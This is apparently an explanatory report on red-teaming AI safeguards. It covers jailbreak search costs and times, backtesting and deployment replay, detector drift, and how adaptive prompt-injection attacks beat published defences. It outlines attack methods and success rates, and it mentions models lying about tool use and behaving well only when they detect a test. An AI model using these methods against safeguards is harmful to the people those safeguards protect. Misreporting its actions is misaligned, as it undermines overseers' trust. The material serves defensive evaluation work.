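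Some real testing can be finished sooner with more computers. If a tester has a list of 1,500 attacks and none depends on the result of another, they can be run in any order or all at once. OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would take about three days if spread evenly over 10,000 chips.

Adding more computers helps less when each attempt depends on the result of the last one. Suppose an attack requires four discoveries in a fixed order, for example which filter is blocking the answer, what that filter fails to recognise, how to get the model to answer in that form, and how to make the result work for other requests. If each takes 10 hours on average, the whole attack still takes 40 hours on average. But the chance of finding it now depends on how the 160 hours are divided, as the table shows for teams that don't share their results.

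| How the 160 hours are divided | Attack needs one discovery | Attack needs four in order |
|---|---|---|
| One team for 160 hours | 98% | Over 99% |
| 8 teams for 20 hours | 98% | 71% |
| 32 teams for 5 hours | 98% | 5% |

With 32 teams and five hours, each team is still working on its first or second discovery when time runs out. If every team learned of each discovery immediately, all 32 could move on to the next step together, and the time limit would matter much less. In practice, people need time to explain their findings and understand those of others, so real teams will fall somewhere between instant sharing and no sharing.

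Running the same program on more computers also adds less than bringing in more teams. A thousand copies of a search that never tries translation will not find an attack that depends on translation, however long they run. For the same reason, two teams with different backgrounds may do better than one team with twice the hours.

Nobody can test a fix before it exists, so fixing an attack and testing again must happen in sequence, however many people are available. Suppose each round takes one day to find an attack and two days to fix it. A six-day window then allows two rounds, and a 30-day window allows ten. If automation shortens the search to an hour but engineers still need two days for the fix, the six-day window allows only about three rounds.

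### What FAR.AI found with 1,500 attacks per model

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a quantitative comparison of random and skilled searching. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, such as role-play framings and text encodings, and wrote software to combine them. The software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more from the same kind of parts. FAR.AI then ran all 1,500 against four leading models.

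The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. To save money, the testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than four. They then tried the attacks that passed a second screen on all 72 requests per domain.

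| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of the expert's. On Grok 4.5, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. Treating attackers as random samplers therefore underestimated the expert's success rate by a factor of 26 on Gemini and 12 on Grok. The random search was much better at showing where the models were weak, since the expert's attacks did best in the same domains where random ones had already worked.

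The expert designed one set of attacks for all the models and didn't adjust it to any of them. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an attacker who learns from what works could probably find many more successful attacks.

Timm and colleagues had to calculate the $14,200 figure because the search found no jailbreaks whose cost they could measure. Under the rule of three, when a search finds none, the largest expected number consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about three. They therefore calculated what each jailbreak would cost if the search had been expected to find three. The figure applies to someone who uses FAR.AI's tools and picks attacks at random from the same pool. It excludes the cost of building the tools and is of little use for estimating the cost to an attacker with a new idea.

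The random search also tried only 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations of the building blocks. There may well be no universal jailbreaks among the rest, but by the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws still allows up to 0.3% of the combinations, or about 300,000, to be universal jailbreaks.

Scoring errors could hide some jailbreaks too. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 responses by hand and found that the automated scoring had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but they don't think this affects the ranking. That seems right, since they counted hundreds on one side and none on the other.

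FAR.AI finished each round of testing within about a week by automating attacks that don't depend on one another. It left out attacks that search step by step against a live model, because running them for so many requests would have cost too much. These attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so the omission matters most for the two models with a clean result.

### How long experts need

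In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compares how long its red team took to jailbreak two systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. On the later one, the expert needed over seven hours and had to invent a new attack. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then.

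The time needed to jailbreak a single model varies greatly with the type of harmful content. In one case, it took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the institute's red team. FAR.AI's results fit this pattern, since its random search found no universal jailbreak for biology even on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that quotes only the biology figure will make its safeguards against other harmful content look much stronger than they are.

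More recently, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives a time of about six hours for what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. When another system refused a dangerous request, the article says, the red team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts until the system complied.

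According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI had put far more computing time into its own automated search than any outside tester could. This suggests that a few hours of work by the right experts can find jailbreaks that a very large automated search doesn't. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's search had missed these jailbreaks, because it isn't clear how much of that search came before the institute's tests.

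FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks each on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreaks, while UK AISI found them in both. Both results can be correct because FAR.AI tested the models after launch, when OpenAI had already fixed the specific attacks UK AISI had reported. FAR.AI also used a preset list of attacks, while UK AISI's experts could change theirs as they went. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so people don't have to do all of the adapting themselves.

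These times are rough because each comes from one search, or at most a few. If the chance of finding an attack is the same every hour and one search takes seven hours, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 280 hours. The institute's red team is also unusually skilled, and the institute expects in its report that a novice would need far longer.

Even so, the times suggest that a few days is often long enough for a strong team to find its first universal jailbreak. If the average time were seven hours, a team would find one within a 40-hour week more than 99% of the time. The time pressure comes afterwards, when engineers have to fix the attack and testers have to look for the next one. According to Penligent, UK AISI expected further red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to find similar attacks. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to its safeguards after the institute reported its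 jailbreak, and the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

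## What can a backtest on past attacks show?

After engineers fix a jailbreak, testers can save the attack and rerun it on every later version of the model, which takes far less effort than finding it did. A backtest does this with many recorded attacks, or with recorded conversations of every kind. The conclusions testers can draw depend on which records they use and whether they keep events in chronological order.

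### How banks count exceptions

Backtesting comes from finance. Each day, a bank's risk model estimates how much the bank could lose on its trades, and the actual loss should stay below that estimate on 99% of days. To check the model, the bank counts the "exceptions", the past days when it lost more than the model had estimated. The Basle Committee of banking supervisors made this a formal test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996).

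The test covers 250 trading days, or about a year, in which an accurate model should have two or three exceptions. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. For a model in the red zone, the supervisor normally makes the bank hold more capital. The version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* effective from January 2023 keeps these limits but calls the middle zone amber.

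The middle (yellow) zone exists because 250 days are too few to separate good models from bad ones reliably. By the Basle Committee's calculations, an accurate model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time by chance. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should on average, yet it has four or fewer 43.9% of the time. A bank in the yellow zone therefore has to show that its model is sound.

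These calculations assume that an exception on one day doesn't make another more likely. The committee acknowledged that this assumption can fail when markets change abruptly, because a model can then produce many exceptions for a single reason. It added that no model based on past market behaviour is immune to such changes.

The assumption often fails when predicting what an opponent will do. Attackers study a model's safeguards to find weaknesses, whereas market changes aren't aimed at the losses that one bank's model leaves out. Attackers also copy one another's successes, so thousands of failures can have the same cause. And a developer may never learn about a successful jailbreak, while a bank sees every exception in its accounts.

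For AI, a backtest is therefore better at showing that a safeguard fails than that it works. If an old public attack gets through, anyone who finds it online can use it on launch day. Testers who see the system block every old attack know only that it stops those attacks in their original form.

### Regression suites

The simplest backtest is a regression suite, a stored set of tests built from past failures that every new version must pass. Suppose engineers fix the theatre chatbot that named the murderer while playing a retired stagehand. To add this failure to the suite, testers save the whole conversation along with the system prompt, safeguards and settings, because the same words may have a different effect in another configuration. They also write a scoring rule, under which the chatbot fails if it reveals the murderer's identity, however it phrases the reply.

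Testers then add variants of the attack, such as versions with a retired usher or a different play, or the same request in French. If the engineers' fix only blocks the word "stagehand", the chatbot will pass the original test but fail the one with the usher. The suite should also include an innocent question about what stagehands do, to detect a fix that blocks too much.

A model's answers vary, so each test needs several runs. With 30 runs, testers have a 4% chance of missing an attack that still works 10% of the time.

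Testers need to rerun the suite even when their own code hasn't changed. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) discusses assistants built into products such as clinical research platforms. The model's supplier may replace it with a new version, or someone may edit the prompt templates or the documents the assistant looks up. Any of these changes can make an assistant fail a test it passed before. Suites also catch failures that carry over from one model to the next, like the old public jailbreak that worked unmodified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

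### Replaying recorded traffic

A regression suite tests only for failures somebody has already noticed. Developers can look for others by replaying ordinary conversations through the new model, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5.6. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI developed the method and how well it predicted the behaviour of earlier models.

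The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated auditor searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model also checks them for 20 known kinds, ranging from hateful content to lying about tool use. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast rate of that problem for the new model. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

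The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-5.4 was the strictest test because they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. But they had improved the method and revised the forecasts after the model's release, so these were not purely pre-release predictions. The table shows some of the better and worse forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

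| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted that the behaviour would become less common, when in fact it became three times as common.

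Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set much like a regression suite, made up of prompts from real use that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. A stored set can also stop being useful. For extremist content, all four models had a failure rate of zero on the stored prompts, but in real use the rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

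Replay did less well against the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but had no advantage on the researchers' main statistical measure, partly because many misbehavior rates barely changed. It was more useful where rates did change, and developers most need to know about those cases.

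Differences between the replay system and the live product caused most of the largest errors, and changes in what users asked mattered less. If the replay system had matched the live product perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the replay system but can't control what users ask.

The method also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from a test, it labeled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of those from conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the result.

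These figures measure how often a model misbehaves in everyday use, where few people are attacking it, so none of them is an attack success rate. OpenAI says replay can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and that it complements red-teaming but doesn't replace it.

Replay is also poorly suited to attacks that develop over a conversation. Someone who breaks a model over ten messages writes the tenth after reading the old model's ninth answer. In a replay, the new model is given the old model's earlier answers and writes only the final reply. Had it answered from the start, it might have refused the third message, which would have made the attacker try something else, or given in at the fourth. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting misbehaviour in general traffic, where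 such attacks are rare.

Agents are harder to test this way, because a replayed agent could send a real email or delete a real file. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's staff used coding agents. When a judging model had to tell the real session from the simulated one, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first. That rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code and a database of past tool responses. Testers could probably use a similar set-up to replay recorded prompt injections without exposing live systems.

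### Tests that respect the calendar

Filters and other safeguards that learn from examples need a different kind of backtest. Scoring a filter on the attacks it learned from will greatly overstate how well it works, so testers set some attacks aside for scoring. They usually choose these at random. In a dated test, they instead train the filter on attacks up to a certain day and score it on later ones.

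The difference matters because attacks tend to be variants of one another. If an archive contains 50 versions of the same role-play, a random split might put 40 in the training set and 10 in the test set. The filter then only has to recognise close variants of attacks it was trained on. Information from the test set has leaked into the training set, even though no attack is in both.

Suppose a filter catches 97% of attacks from familiar families and 30% of attacks from new ones. If new families make up a share *q* of later attacks, the filter will catch 0.97 × (1 − *q*) + 0.30 × *q* of them. With *q* at 40%, that is 58.2% plus 12%, or about 70%. If the developer tested the filter on a random split of past attacks, with every family in both the training and test sets, they would measure a catch rate of about 97% and expect to miss about 3 later attacks in 100 instead of about 30.

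Even a small share of new families greatly increases the number of missed attacks. When *q* is 10%, the filter catches about 90% of later attacks, so it misses more than three times as many as estimated from the random split.

The argument for dated tests comes from malware research. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argues that two mistakes commonly inflate the scores of Android malware detectors. Published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1 had seemed to suggest that the problem was solved. One mistake is to split the data without regard to time, so that a detector may train on apps newer than those it is tested on. The other is to test on a mix of malicious and harmless apps that doesn't resemble the mix in real use. The paper presents a testing framework that rules out both mistakes and uses it to evaluate three published detectors on 129,000 apps spanning more than three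 years.

The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may not perform consistently over time even when developers retrain them. The framework can score a detector over a specific period, such as the next three months. For a developer who plans to update a filter every quarter, that score is more useful than an average over several years.

### How a jailbreak detector aged in 2023

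Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to jailbreaks in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless requests come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT.

About 900 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, which the researchers relabelled by hand. The other 3,000 simulate what people might have sent. The researchers took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked, and drew ten for each day. Half the draws favoured jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest techniques. The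 researchers then paired almost every jailbreak with a harmful request from another source.

A detector was trained on the first month and tested on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The next table shows how much retraining helped when false alarms were limited to at most 0.1% of harmless requests.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, whole test | Jailbreaks caught, last month |
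|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% | Not given separately |

Surprisingly, people didn't have to label any messages after the first month. Each week, the detector labelled the new messages as jailbreaks or harmless requests, and the researchers trained the next version as if every label were right. This worked because new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the current detector to recognise most of them.

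Retraining a detector on its own labels works less well when the detector starts out making too many mistakes, because it then learns from its wrong labels. When the researchers used only one week of correctly labelled data and allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, the detector retrained this way caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught with no retraining.

A loss of about five percentage points in nine months is small compared with the drop from 97% to 70% in the illustration, but the test conditions favored the detector. Piet and colleagues included only human-written jailbreaks that fit in a single message and work for many requests, and they assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Also, 3,000 of the samples came from just 76 jailbreaks, so most of them appeared many times in the data.

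The detector may also have benefited from its base model, Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024, after the last jailbreak in the dataset. The model's training data could have included discussions of these jailbreaks. If so, the detector had information from after the test's cut-off date, and a detector built in early 2023 would have become outdated faster. A strict dated test has to apply the cut-off date to everything a safeguard learns from, including its base model's training data.

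Piet and colleagues also tried two types of attack that were absent from the data, both of which use a program to generate text that weakens the model's refusals. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the retrained detector caught 10% of one type and 14% of the other. If such attacks made up 40% of the total and the detector caught 12% of them, its overall rate would fall from 99.7% to about 65%. The illustration's 30% rate for new families is therefore optimistic for attacks as unfamiliar as these.

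For attacks of this kind, the researchers suggest a second method, called active monitoring. When a model gives a harmful answer, a program separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If it works for several types of harm, it is probably a jailbreak, whatever it looks like. This method caught 51% of one unfamiliar type and 79% of the other. But it can recognise an attack only after the attack has worked, so it is better suited to finding new examples for the archive than to protecting the model.

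### What the archive leaves out

A backtest can't include attacks that nobody noticed. If an attacker gets a harmful answer and tells no one, the conversation may look like any other to the developer's systems. Developers can find some of these attacks by reviewing more traffic. When Piet and colleagues checked 1,200 suspicious WildChat conversations by hand, they found 54 jailbreaks in data they had intended to use as harmless examples. Developers can also search old traffic again each time they build a better detector.

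Comparing the results of two search methods gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. Suppose a detector finds 80 jailbreaks in a month of traffic, and a separate search of the same traffic finds 50, of which the detector had found 40. The detector caught 80% of what the other search found. If it also caught 80% of all the jailbreaks, there were about 100. The two searches found 90 different jailbreaks, so both missed about 10. This estimate assumes that the searches fail independently. An attack that one method misses is probably harder for the other to find as well, so the real number is likely to be higher, and there is no way to correct for this completely.

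Old attacks may also be irrelevant to a new product's abilities. An archive of jailbreaks from last year's chat model, for example, contains no calendar invitations with hidden instructions, because that model couldn't read calendars. Testers can adapt some old attacks, such as by moving a known injection from a web page into an invitation. They can also give more weight to recent traffic, which Williams and colleagues think might have improved their forecasts. But when a product gains an entirely new ability, no record of attacks on it exists, and testers can create one only through new red-teaming.

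Privacy limits also keep some conversations out of a backtest. OpenAI replayed only conversations whose users allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts and API traffic, as well as conversations with attached files, which it excluded for technical reasons. People who plan to misuse a model have more reason than most to use a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the missing conversations probably contain more than their share of attacks. Removing names and other identifying details lets a developer reuse only the conversations that it already has permission to analyse.

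Outside testers have even less data because developers usually can't share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post, but they can use public data such as WildChat. When OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for a rough comparison between companies, but the conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and contain little of the work that people now give to agents. A developer could also run an outsider's test on its own servers and share only the totals, but the outsider would have to trust the developer to run it properly.

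### Mistakes in using the archive

Even a good archive becomes misleading if engineers use it too often. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which would stop 90% of attacks in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 attacks. If the versions make their mistakes on different attacks, their scores will vary by luck, and the best score will typically be about 94%. The team releases that version and expects it to miss 6% of attacks, but it misses 10%. In finance and elsewhere, people call this backtest overfitting. The problem gets worse when engineers study the failures and adjust the filter until it stops every attack it had missed, because the filter may then learn little beyond the wording of those 200 attacks.

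Testers should hide some attacks from the engineers, so the engineers can't tune the filter to them, and use those attacks only for a final check. The hidden set becomes less useful each time engineers see a score, because the score helps them choose the next version, so testers have to replace the set regularly. The best replacement is a set of attacks that arrived after the engineers finished the filter, because nobody could have tuned it to them. Testers should also report how many versions they tried, because a score of 94% is stronger evidence if it came from the only version than if it was the best of 20.

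Late labels cause a subtler problem. An attack may arrive in March and pass as harmless until an analyst recognises it in May. If testers simulate a filter trained at the end of March and give it the correct label, they use information that no one had at the time. To prevent this, they can record when each attack arrived and when someone identified it, and train only on labels that existed by the simulated training date.

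The same delay makes the newest part of the archive look safer than it was, because people haven't yet identified some of the attacks in it. Testers can score that period again a few months later. To get the missing labels sooner, they would have to pay more people to review traffic. Piet and colleagues considered it impossible in practice to have people label every message each week, so it matters that their detector could learn from its own labels, at least while attacks changed slowly.

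Finally, a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on a test that contains only attacks. Testers therefore also need harmless messages in realistic proportions, as Pendlebury and colleagues argued about testing malware detectors. The jailbreak dataset has five harmless requests for every attack. If a detector caught 99.7% of those attacks and raised a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless requests, more than 99% of its alarms would be correct.

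Now suppose that a service handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are attacks. The same detector would catch nearly all 100, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so only 9% of its alarms would be right. If it blocked every message it flagged, ten ordinary users would lose an answer for each attack it stopped. This is the easiest problem with backtests to fix, because a developer's archive has plenty of ordinary messages to include.

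## Why can a system that stops every known attack fall to a new one?

Most attacks in an archive are older than the safeguard that a developer tests on them. The developer has seen these attacks, or similar ones, and has had time to respond. After launch, the safeguard stays the same until its next update, while attackers can study how it behaves and change their approach. An attack designed or adjusted in response to a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

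In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that a defense was easy to fix once they knew which attack it had to stop, but helped only a little before that. On three small open models, they placed examples of refused requests ahead of each user's message, then tried a jailbreak that the examples didn't cover. It worked 53% of the time with no protection, 41% with general examples, and 43% with examples from a different jailbreak. Four examples that matched the attack brought the average success rate below 10%.

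### Who moves last

Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the probability that attack *a* gets through safeguard *D*. A fixed-list test runs *m* stored attacks and reports their average success rate, *F*(*D*) = (1/*m*) × [*s*(*a*₁, *D*) + … + *s*(*a*ₘ, *D*)].

An attacker cares about the best attack they can find. *V*(*D*, *B*) is the largest *s*(*a*, *D*) among the attacks that a search can find with a budget *B* of queries, hours or money. The search depends on *D* because the attacker uses each response to decide what to try next.

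In the earlier example of one prompt in a thousand that always works, *F* is 0.1%, but *V* is 100% for anyone who can try them all. Even if *F* is zero, *V* can still be 100%, because the best attack may not be on the list.

An attacker also benefits from choosing after the developer. Suppose the theatre's chatbot can run only one filter, which catches either role-play or translated requests. The developer's list contains only role-play attacks, so they pick the role-play filter and measure an attack success rate of zero. A visitor then asks in French and gets the ending. If the developer had picked the translation filter, the visitor could have used role-play instead.

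If the developer chooses a safeguard *D* after seeing the attack *a*, the attacker's success is the maximum over *a* of the minimum over *D* of *s*(*a*, *D*), which is 0 in this example. If the attacker chooses *a* after seeing *D*, it is the minimum over *D* of the maximum over *a*, which is 1. Attackers never do worse by moving last in this or any similar game. In a fixed-list test, the developer moves last, so a safeguard can look much stronger than it will be after launch.

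Adaptive tests usually give the attacker a budget for each task and report the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded. This differs from sending the same prompt repeatedly, where results vary between tries only by chance.

### The US agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) measured how much an attacker gains by adapting attacks to a particular model. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich. In AgentDojo, an agent does tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking) and comes across hidden instructions while it works.

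The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks. Red-teamers from the American and British institutes wrote new attacks against it using a random subset of the office tasks, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest standard attack.

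The 11% is the best result among the old attacks, so comparing an average with a maximum doesn't explain the increase. Wording that fits only the practice tasks doesn't explain it either, because the red-teamers measured success on held-back tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red-teamers had developed them only for the office.

CAISI also measured how much repetition alone helps an attacker. Across five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, the average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% within 25 tries. Success rates varied widely between tasks, and a task with a low success rate could still be the most damaging one.

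### Twelve published safeguards, tested again

The January tests involved a single model. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published safeguards. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The paper used automated attacks, in which a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the most promising ones to write the next. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work against each safeguard.

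| Kind of safeguard | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra text in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching over 95%; RPO 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ 100%; MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor over 90%; PIGuard 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works; Data Sentinel over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

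On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% against their system. These figures were correct, but only for attackers who never changed their attacks.

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step in the user's task and contained nothing obviously harmful, so a filter could not have flagged them without also blocking many ordinary messages. Training on known attacks failed because the sets of examples were small, and models learned to resist those examples but not new ones.

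The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset where the researchers compared people with the automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time. A single attacker would probably do worse than the group.

The percentages can't be used to rank the safeguards, because the researchers tested different safeguards on different benchmarks. They also tested most safeguards separately, whereas a commercial product may combine several with account monitoring. They say that filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, even though adaptive attacks also got past several filters used together.

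### Cisco's study of 15 models

Attackers can also adapt within a single conversation, by rephrasing after a refusal or escalating gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared these attacks with single prompts on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The two Cisco researchers used 30,090 single-turn prompts (2,006 per model) and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows eight of the results.

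| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Gemini 3 Pro did four times worse under multi-turn attacks than under single-prompt attacks, and GPT-5.4 did nine times worse. Amazon's three Nova models did much better. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, even though single prompts broke it about a third of the time.

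Cisco's single prompts worked better against Nova Lite than its conversations did. The best multi-turn attack can't be worse than the best single-turn one, because an attacker could open the conversation with the best single prompt. But Cisco reports averages over two different sets of attacks, and it chose some of the single prompts for their high success rates. The study is therefore good evidence that one kind of test doesn't predict the other, though it doesn't measure the most an attacker could achieve in either.

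Cisco calculates its success rates by dividing successful attacks by total attacks. The 6,986 attacks took place in 1,456 conversations, an average of about five per conversation, so the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once is probably higher than the rates in the table.

The largest difference within a single model came from turning on reasoning, a setting that makes the model work through a problem before it answers. This cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate by 44.83 percentage points, roughly half. Testing the model only with reasoning on would have greatly understated the risk to customers who leave it off.

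Cisco sells security products and advises customers on defending against AI attacks, so it benefits commercially when buyers doubt models' built-in safeguards. It also tested the models without the filters and system prompts of finished products. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such layers reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. Cisco did publish the results that went against its argument. In its subtitle, Cisco says that closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure, which is fair for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok but not for Nova 2 Lite.

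### Is the gap narrowing?

Later comparisons still find that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of safeguards on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The best fixed attack on each safeguard succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 points. *PIArena* (2026), which introduced a platform for testing safeguards against prompt injection, found that its adaptive attack beat fixed ones against nearly every safeguard it tested.

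The gap is much larger for attacks from real websites. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered between September 2025 and September 2026. They replayed a sample unchanged against seven other agents, on 1,024 tasks each. When an injection failed, an AI model studied what the agent had done and rewrote the attack, with up to 64 attempts per task.

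| Agent's model | Original injection | After adaptation | After adaptation, where the attacker needed an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

On the original injections, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look almost equally safe, and both look safer than Sonnet 5. After the attacker adapts the injections, Sonnet 5 is by far the safest of the four models. Its advantage is greatest when the attacker needs the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just give a misleading answer.

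*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the best evidence on the trend, because it tests successive Gemini models against the same attackers. It reports that fixed attacks on simple agents had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. The researchers built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can see one another's best results. For each of 100 tasks, the agents had up to 320 tries to make the defending model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the share of tasks on which they succeeded.

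| Defending model | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87% | 97% | 99% |
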